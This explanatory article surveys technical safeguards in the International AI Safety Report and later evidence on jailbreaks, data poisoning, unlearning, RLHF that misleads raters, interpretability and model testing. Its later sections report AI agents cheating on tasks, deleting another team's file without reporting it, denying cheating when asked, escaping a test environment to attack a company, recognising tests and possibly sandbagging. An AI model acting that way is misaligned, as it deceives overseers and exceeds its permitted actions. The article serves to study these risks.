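# Technical risk mitigation and its limits in the International AI Safety Report (lead writer Daniel Privitera)

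## The report, Privitera's part in it and what it concludes about safeguards

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and which techniques reduce those risks. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Daniel Privitera, who heads the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, was lead writer of the report's first two editions.

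The last of the report's three main parts covers technical safeguards, which are technical measures meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Some safeguards change the model, which is the trained network itself. For example, developers can train GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests. Others are part of the system, which includes the model, its filters, its interface and other components. The ChatGPT app that ran on GPT-4 is a system, and a filter that blocks a dangerous answer before it reaches the user is a safeguard at this level. The International AI Safety Report found that many safeguards help, but that developers can't fully rely on any of them.

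### Editions and contributors

The report began at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Seventy-five experts produced an interim edition in about six months, in time for the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio (2024) introduced that edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, as "only the beginning of a journey".

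The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a third summit, held in Paris. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) credits the work to 96 experts, including an advisory panel whose members were nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The writers had full discretion over the content and recommend no policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers, so firms whose safeguards were being assessed could comment on the text but had no say over the final wording. The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024, and their judgements apply to the safeguards of that time.

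The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, covers a year of work on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It narrows the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, copyright, privacy and environmental effects. The 2025 report therefore remains the fuller source on safeguards that protect personal data.

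### Privitera's roles and his own statements

Privitera was lead writer of both the interim report and the 2025 report, alongside Sören Mindermann as scientific lead. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the Second Key Update and the 2026 report. The Second Key Update lists Privitera and Mindermann in its writing group as "Interim Lead 2026". The 2026 report lists Privitera as special adviser to the chair, a role he held during the planning phase from February to July 2025 before becoming a consultant to the team. The "Interim Lead" label presumably refers to the same months.

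These titles do not make the findings Privitera's own. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 report, the text does not represent the views of the chair, of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups" or of the governments that supported it. The interim report uses the same wording, and the two later publications soften it to "does not necessarily represent". The chair has ultimate responsibility for all four.

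The title of lead writer also does not show who drafted a given passage, because specialists led individual sections. MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report* page names Tobin South as the leader of the 2025 sections on privacy risks and privacy methods. For the 2026 edition, CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) credits the section on technical safeguards to Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT. The 2026 report gives the clearest description of the role. Its lead writers help to direct a team of more than 30 people and help decide which reviewers' comments to adopt. If the 2025 edition worked in a similar way, Privitera helped to lead the writing and made some of the choices about the final text, but he cannot be credited with or blamed for a particular finding about safeguards.

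Under his own name, Privitera has mostly written and spoken about regulation and the capacity of governments. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, from strict rules in the EU's AI Act. Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, interviewed Privitera about the dispute. He said he wanted strict rules for the strongest models only, and that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe. A year later, Privitera and Leicht (2024), in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, complained that other countries were setting up AI security authorities and recruiting technical staff with a determination that Germany showed far too little of. His think tank, KIRA, works on the same subjects. The German parliament's lobby register, in Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists him as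 its managing director, donations as its main source of funds, and its 2025 spending on lobbying as 110,001 to 120,000 euros.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, appears to be the closest Privitera has come to putting his name to a position on safeguards outside the report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a vice-chair of Working Group 3, which Bengio chaired, for the chapter on safety and security. The chapter's nine chairs and vice-chairs also issued a joint statement, which is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, but they do not discuss which safeguards work. They say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they warn that the law's threshold, a fixed amount of computing power spent on training, might soon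 cover hundreds of models. That matches what Privitera had argued in 2023. They also ask for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and for a staff of 100 in the EU's AI safety unit.

The chapter's text comes closer to that question. Companies that sign the chapter recognise that finding the most effective methods for ensuring safety "remains an evolving challenge", and that they should keep assessing whether their mitigations work. This fits well with the 2025 report's findings. But the chapter went through several rounds of drafting with feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, so it is weak evidence of what Privitera himself thinks.

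### The central conclusion

The main finding on safeguards, given in the summary of the 2025 report, is that several technical approaches can help to manage risks, but in many cases the best of them "still have highly significant limitations", with "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" of the kind "available in other safety-critical domains". In aviation or nuclear power, engineers estimate how often a component will fail and show that the resulting risk stays below a set limit. At the time of the report, no AI developer could give a comparable figure for, say, the chance that a chatbot would provide someone with working instructions for a weapon over a year.

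The interim report said that existing methods could reduce risks but could not prove a system safe. Both editions say, in almost the same words, that the available methods "all have limitations". The 2025 edition is slightly more hopeful in tone, since its key findings describe risk management techniques as "nascent, but progress is possible".

The central finding is that people can defeat a safeguard, that its real-world effectiveness may be unknown, and that it may be impossible to prove that it makes a system safe. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

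The claim that safeguards can be defeated is about robustness, which means behaving safely across a wide range of circumstances. Adversarial robustness means doing so even when someone is trying to cause a failure. According to the 2025 report, no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs, and attackers can get around the protections added in training with "low to moderate effort". Often they need only a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. This claim is the easiest of the three to establish, because one successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail. However, one attack is little evidence of how often people succeed, how much effort they need or whether any harm follows.

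The report uses "evidence gap" to mean a question that policymakers need answered but existing research does not answer. One of the main gaps in the 2025 report is how much different measures reduce risks in real-world contexts. The report found that most risk management efforts were "not yet validated, standardised, or widely used". A safeguard's benefit is hard to measure partly because it depends on facts outside the AI system. A model's refusal to answer a question about a pathogen matters a good deal if the person asking could have used the answer and could not have found it elsewhere, and hardly at all otherwise. Measuring the benefit therefore requires knowing how skilled real attackers are. AI companies also make measurement harder because they often share little of what they know about their own systems.

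In the Second Key Update, published ten months later, Bengio and colleagues report better training and monitoring techniques but still find it "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". They attribute this partly to how quickly companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on them.

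A safety guarantee is a proof, or a justified numerical bound, that a system will not do a specified harmful thing. The 2025 report states outright that computer scientists cannot give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y", or even approximate ones. It is less clear about whether this will change. It describes such guarantees as "not yet possible" in one passage, which leaves the matter to future research, but elsewhere it says that modern systems "may be too complex" for anyone to give guarantees about their performance, which suggests a lasting limit.

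Vaccines show that the three claims need not all be true together. Some vaccinated people still fall ill, and no doctor can prove that a particular patient will stay healthy. But trials measure how much illness a vaccine prevents, which is why health authorities rely on it. The 2025 report uses vaccines, masks and hand-washing to illustrate defence in depth, the layering of several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Nobody has run equivalent trials for most AI safeguards. An imperfect safeguard could still be well worth having, and several layered together more so, but a government that wants to depend on them needs to know roughly how often they fail.

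### Two causes that affect every method

Engineers usually gain confidence in a product by testing it under the conditions in which it will be used and by working out from its design how it will behave. Both are difficult with general-purpose AI, whichever safeguard a developer chooses.

AI systems are hard to test because they have so many possible uses. People may ask the same system for medical advice, a check of computer code or a picture, and they can type anything they like. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> different strings of twenty words. Nearly all are nonsense, but no tester can list the ones that matter. The 2025 report points out that the existence of thousands of languages adds to the problem, and some researchers have found that safety training can fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. Systems that also process images and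 sound widen the range further. Some effects, such as those on a society where many people use the system, do not show up in a laboratory at all. Developers can therefore test only a sample of cases before release. Adding a safeguard does not remove the difficulty, because a filter or a trained refusal has to work across the same range of uses as the model.

Reasoning from the design fails because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than directly from its developers' design. Developers set up a process in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, millions of times until the model's output matches the training data. The 2025 report compares what is known about the resulting models to what is known about growing brains or biological cells, rather than aeroplanes or power plants. Developers of a web search engine can explain what individual files and lines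 of code do and investigate why a particular result came up, but developers of a language model mostly cannot, because the model spreads what it has learned across many of its internal units. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally and why it produces a given output, had made some progress by 2025 but could not yet give developers a comparable understanding.

A developer who finds that a model gives dangerous advice can train it further and test it again, but usually cannot inspect it to see whether the tendency has gone or has only become harder to trigger. With ordinary software, the developer could look for the code that causes the fault.

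Neither difficulty would be as serious alone. Much ordinary software also accepts more inputs than anyone could test, and its engineers make up for this by reasoning about the code. If a model had only a few uses, developers could test them all and worry less about its inner workings. But general-purpose AI has a very broad range of uses, and its developers do not understand how it works. Together, these problems worsen at least two of the four further technical challenges listed in the 2025 report. AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight, encounter more untested situations. The "evaluation gap", the report's name for the immaturity of current safety tests, is hard to close for the same reasons.

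Controls outside the AI system avoid some of this. Checks on who buys the equipment and reagents for a biological attack do not depend on anyone understanding the model, and the 2025 report includes them in defence in depth. But they help only against harms that require physical materials, which excludes most scams, most hacking and nearly all malfunctions.

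## Training models to behave safely and looking inside them

Developers usually train a general-purpose model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of pieces of data, mostly from the internet, and picks up both useful and harmful knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model with a far smaller set of examples and ratings so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. Most of the training methods in the 2025 report are forms of fine-tuning. They change how a model tends to behave but leave much of what it learned in pre-training in place.

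### Learning from human approval

The usual fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They need the reward model because people could never rate all the outputs that training requires.

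RLHF has a weakness: it optimizes only for the predicted human rating, and an output can look right to a person when it is wrong. If people tend to approve of long, confident or flattering answers, the reward model learns that preference and training reinforces it. The 2025 report notes that several widely used chatbots agree with a user's opinions whether or not they are true, which researchers call sycophancy. The 2026 report gives the example of a user who shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and gets only praise.

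Worse, training for approval may make a model's errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

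The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using one reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and another based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

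| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

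Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the models had mostly become more convincing. In the first case, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They reported that the question-answering model now backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs had become harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the judges wrote.

These were small models, and experts with more time would have caught more of the errors. But the raters developers rely on for training are often short of time too, and outputs get harder to check as models take on harder tasks. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues describe 2025 work on correcting misleading patterns in human ratings and on giving raters tools to find errors. The 2026 report still warns that optimising too much for approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic.

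Another approach changes what the human judge sees. Scalable oversight covers methods for helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't do or check themselves, such as hard science questions. In debate, the best-known method, a model argues with itself over the right answer and a person decides which side is right. Developers could then train the model on those decisions. Debate depends on false answers being harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

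By the end of 2024, some experiments had found that debate helped people reach the right answers to hard questions, and there were early signs that training models to debate made them easier to supervise. But the clear gains came on a simple reading comprehension task, and results on other tasks, such as mathematics problems, were mixed. Debate may suit reading because a debater can quote the passage to expose a false claim, while a judge who can't follow a proof has nothing so easy to check. The gains on reading are still encouraging, because Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training for approval misled people on that kind of task.

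Even a model that gets correct feedback throughout its training can behave badly in situations that the training did not cover.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the main defence against people who try to make a model misbehave. Developers or outside testers search for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train it to handle those inputs properly. Nearly all leading models go through it.

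The method needs examples, so it covers only the kinds of failure that someone has already found. Testers can automate the search, but no search can cover every possible input. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release in 2024. A quick response helps once someone has noticed a new kind of attack. In one study cited in the 2025 report, a system stopped more than 95% of attacks of a given kind after its developers had seen a single example.

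The 2025 report judged that attackers had the advantage, although it was unclear how often anyone outside research used jailbreaks to cause harm. By November 2025 the situation had improved a little. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, and they say the success rates developers reported for it had been falling. Attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. In one public exercise, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

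The figure for ten attempts gives a rough idea of how much persistence helps. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 50% chance over ten attempts then means that *p* is about 6.7%, and the chance over fifty attempts is about 97%. A safeguard that stops about 93 in 100 attempts would therefore stop only about 3 in 100 people who try fifty times.

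The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which could make its predictions too low or too high. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better than it predicts. But if ten attempts always broke half of the models and no number of attempts broke the other half, fifty attempts would work no better than ten.

A recent contest suggests that attempts are far from independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security startup, includes results from an attack contest in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every message had independently had that chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people succeeded. Many of the others may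 have given up early, but skill probably matters a great deal too, in which case the average is a poor guide to what an expert could do. Success rates also varied widely by model, from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt.

Attackers can also interfere with the training data. Researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents can implant a trigger, so that specific prompts produce an output the developer does not want. The number needed did not depend on the size of the model. Adversarial training is of limited use here, because a developer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to come across it in testing. The finding does not establish how much harm an attacker could do with a trigger.

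### Suppressing a capability or removing it

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information. Researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about any dangerous subject, so the knowledge must already have been there, and the safety training had suppressed it.

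Machine unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model. Researchers first proposed it to protect privacy and copyright, and later applied it to knowledge that could help someone make explosives or biological weapons. If unlearning worked fully, the model could not provide the information even if people tried to extract it, asked in another language or trained the model a little further. The 2025 report found that current methods often suppress the knowledge without removing it. They can also damage related useful knowledge, and a model might still work out how to do a harmful task by combining harmless skills.

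Later evidence supports that assessment. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers reversed unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it without the developer's knowledge. It also makes testing harder, since a model can appear to lack a capability that a little training would restore.

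Further training can also cause unintended harm. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Filtering the pre-training data looks more durable, because a model cannot recover material it never saw. According to the 2026 report, filtering is ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Some large developers already use such methods. OpenAI applied several tamper-resistance techniques to the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It then fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

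Filtering also has drawbacks. Pre-training datasets are huge and multilingual, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on who is reading it. Filtering appears to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours such as producing offensive text. It is also hard to use when customers pay for the dangerous skill. A developer might accept a model that knows little virology, but is unlikely to accept one that can't write code, even though coding skill also helps hackers. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

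### How often models still fail

The 2025 report found that no method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. This was still true in the 2026 report, which says developers cannot fully prevent systems from, for example, giving instructions for crimes. Tests from late 2026 measured how often the newest models fail.

Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from the same month, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. These figures come from different attacks than the 2025 ones, so comparing them with the 6.7% estimate would not show whether safeguards have improved.

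The tracker also measures failures that involve no attacker. In its reward hacking test, AI agents carry out ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan counts how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

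Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The margins of error are wide. For example, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

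Even with those margins, the nearly eightyfold gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Models from the same company also differ widely, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. "No method is reliable" is still true of all the models, but it leaves out differences that matter to anyone choosing one.

Cheating has the same cause as the misleading answers in the RLHF study. Developers reward an imperfect measure of success, and the model finds ways to score well without doing what they wanted. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A month earlier, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark had escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

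Telling a model to behave helps, but not enough. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under some instructions than without any. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

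### Looking inside a model

If developers can't trust a model's answers or its account of its own behaviour, they could try to examine how it works. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are mathematical patterns inside a model that match ideas people recognise. They have found features for particular people and places, errors in code, and descriptions of how to make drugs. A developer could use these features to search training data or outputs for dangerous material on a scale human reviewers could not manage. Small studies suggest an AI agent could do part of this search.

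Researchers can also use what they find inside a model to make a behaviour stronger or weaker, either by altering the model's parameters or by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. This sometimes takes less data or computing power than fine-tuning.

The 2025 report gives several reasons to doubt interpretability. Interpretability methods rely on large simplifications, and their explanations can be misleading or fail basic checks. Edits to a model usually work only on narrow behaviours and tend to have side effects elsewhere. Because a model's knowledge is so spread out, a researcher may find one pattern that matches an idea without knowing whether other parts of the model contribute to the same behaviour. The report therefore leaves open whether interpretability could ever support a safety guarantee.

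Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that failed outside the conditions in which it had worked. The method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the probe detected those programs with a score of 99.3%, where chance is 50%. When Wen and colleagues used the method on their own models, whose misleading outputs were a side effect of ordinary training, it did no better than chance. A method's success at finding faults that researchers have planted is therefore weak evidence that it will find unintended ones.

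Understanding models better can also help attackers. One study found that language models represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way internally, which makes refusal easy to switch off. The 2025 report suggests that progress in understanding models may eventually favour the defenders of closed models, because outsiders can't see inside them, but open-weight models lack this protection.

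Developers have started to use interpretability when they assess their models. In 2025 Anthropic began examining its models' internals for signs of their intentions and of whether they could tell they were being tested. A separate proof of concept showed that such tools could help evaluators find harmful behaviour in a language model. The 2025 report had identified an evidence gap about whether interpretability would become useful enough to make a real difference to training and testing. These examples only slightly narrow the gap for testing. The 2026 report says such methods are uncommon and not known to match other ways of evaluating a model, and that developers have made little use of them in the systems they sell.

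The gap on scalable oversight has narrowed less. In January 2025 it was unclear whether AI help for human judges could make models more trustworthy on hard problems, and developers had not yet used the debate methods to train general-purpose AI. The 2026 report found that methods for helping people judge complex work still had limited reliability. It also said the public does not know how much companies use them to train their most advanced models. Outside researchers therefore can't tell whether these methods have contributed to the low failure rates of the best models.

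## What tests of a model can and cannot establish

The failure rates that Gray Swan measured apply to the prompts and tasks it chose. A government deciding whether people can safely use a model needs to know how much harm ordinary use and determined attackers would cause. The 2025 report treats testing as an essential part of managing risk but calls existing risk assessments "severely limited".

### Capability and risk

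A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network. A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Risk, like the benefit of a safeguard, depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to attack and how well their targets defend themselves. According to the 2025 report, model tests cannot provide reliable figures for risk without strong assumptions about how people will use the model.

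Evaluators can assess narrowly defined risks better than broad ones. "False information" is too broad to measure. The 2025 report gives the narrower example of a chatbot that invents a polling station when a voter asks where to vote. Evaluators can count how often the chatbot does this and then try to estimate how many voters will ask it.

Companies often use capability as a stand-in for risk. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Many contain if-then commitments, under which the company will add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues point out that these frameworks typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because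 their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That was a reasonable response to inconclusive tests, but the size of the risk was unknown both before and after the companies added the safeguards.

A recent British test shows how much a model's capability can differ from the risk it poses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models try to break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and its builders did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’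 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

This is strong evidence of a capability, but much weaker evidence of risk. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A company therefore can't tell from the result how likely it is that an OpenAI customer could break into its network. Disabling the safeguards still made sense, because if the models had refused to attack, AISI would have learned nothing about what they could do for someone who got past the refusal.

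### Four layers of assessment

The 2025 report divides tests of general-purpose AI into four layers. The simplest is model testing, in which evaluators give a model a fixed set of tasks, usually a benchmark. The AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, covers seven categories of risk, including misinformation. Anyone can rerun a benchmark and use it to compare models, but it measures a substitute for what evaluators care about. A model that passes the bar exam may still write poor legal briefs, and developers can often raise a benchmark score without reducing the risk it is meant to measure.

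Red-teamers look for inputs that make a model fail, and they adapt to what they find. If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, a red-teamer might ask about the history of explosives and move towards methods over several messages. Programs can try thousands of variations, but current automated attacks miss problems that people can find in long conversations. The results depend on who the testers are, what tools and instructions they have, and how many rounds of testing they do. One study found that companies differ widely in how they run these exercises and use the findings.

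Field testing examines a model under normal conditions of use. One important kind is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. For example, researchers could give two groups the same practice network to attack and let only one group use the model. Uplift studies come closer to measuring risk than the other tests do, because they separate what the model adds from what people could already do. But imitating real use and choosing the right measure of success are hard. The 2025 report suggests borrowing from drug trials, which move through increasingly realistic conditions before a drug goes on sale. Some developers have since run uplift studies on planning biological attacks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors.

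Long-term impact assessment tracks AI's effects on society, such as changes in employment. These effects have many causes, so researchers struggle to say how much AI contributed, and the results arrive long after a company has decided to release a model. But some signs appear early. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

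The 2025 report sets three standards for any such measurement. It is valid if it measures what evaluators mean it to measure, reliable if it gives consistent results under similar conditions, and practical if evaluators can carry it out with the time, money and computing power they have. A benchmark is less valid if its questions were in the model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memorised answers rather than skill. Researchers have found that small changes to a prompt's wording can shift the score, which makes a test less reliable. Using AI to grade the answers makes testing more practical, but AI graders may favour outputs from their own family of models. The report puts validity and reliability ahead of convenience for rigorous assessment.

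### Why a passed test does not show safety

The 2025 report describes existing tests as "spot checks" because they check a model's behavior only in specific situations. If testers find no failures, the model may be safe, its failures may be rare, or the testers may not have tried the situations in which it fails.

A model that passes every test may still fail often in use. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from real use and the model handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. But if people use the model a million times a day, that could mean up to 1,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about three million tests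 without a failure. Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on how serious they are, since working instructions for a weapon can do far more harm than clumsy translations.

Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 test inputs were in English, but a fifth of real inputs are in another language, in which the model fails 1% of the time. The model would then fail 2,000 times a day in that language, twice the supposed maximum, and no number of English tests would reveal those failures. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for inputs that cause failures.

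In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect how sycophantic a version of GPT-4o had become, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Casper and Mindermann explain that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Testers can get closer to the worst case by using a version of the model without trained refusals, giving it tools or making small changes to its internals, but these methods do not produce an upper bound.

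In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release tests fail to predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Benchmarks often overstate a model's usefulness, while safety tests tend to understate the worst it could do.

### Models that recognise tests

The 2026 report found that it had become more common for AI models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Developers did not program the models to detect tests, unlike Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

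When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it thought it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned, or would behave as its developers intended. Apollo could no longer assume that Claude 4.6 behaved the same way outside the tests, though this does not show that it behaved worse.

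If a model can recognise a test, reassuring results become more doubtful than worrying ones. A model that breaks into AISI's network can clearly do so, whether or not it knows the network is a simulation. A model that fails might be incapable, or it might be hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Bad behaviour in a test also needs careful interpretation, since a model might break a rule because it thinks nothing real is at stake. More tests of the same kind would not resolve these doubts, just as more English tests would not reveal failures in another language.

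Researchers are trying to remove the cues that let models recognise tests, design evaluations that are harder to game, and watch for suspicious behaviour during tests. Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear how reliably future models will recognise well-designed tests.

### What outside evaluators can see

Testers outside a company face further limits. The 2025 report notes that some companies gave them only several days with a new model before its release. Many could prompt the model and read its answers but could not fine-tune it or study its internals. Without a version that doesn't refuse requests, they could miss dangerous capabilities.

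Companies want to protect trade secrets, but they can give evaluators more access to a model without publishing it. In a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, an auditor could test a model without being able to copy its parameters, and the developer would not learn exactly which tests the auditor ran. Some researchers also want legal "safe harbours" to protect independent evaluators from being prosecuted or banned from the service. As of July 2026, companies had still not put in place all the secure auditing that was technically possible, according to Casper and Mindermann.

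The evaluation group METR recently got far more access than evaluators usually do. From August to October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

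METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, so its estimate was still quite uncertain after eleven weeks with internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence shows.

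METR gave a second opinion on Anthropic's own risk assessment after seeing internal data and a private version of the company's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No rule guarantees this kind of scrutiny, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report points out that there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

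### Guarantees instead of samples

A safety guarantee would cover situations that nobody has tested. Some researchers hope to provide one with "safe-by-design" systems, which have three parts. A specification describes which outcomes are acceptable, a world model predicts what each action would cause, and a verifier checks the predicted outcome against the specification before the system acts.

For an AI system that controls a chemical plant, the specification might require the pressure in a tank to stay below a certain limit. Before the system opened a valve, the world model would predict the effect on the pressure. The verifier would allow the action only if it could show that the pressure would stay below the limit, or that the chance of exceeding it was acceptably small. The system could then handle combinations of temperatures and flows that never came up in training. People could also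 inspect the reasoning more easily than they can inspect a neural network.

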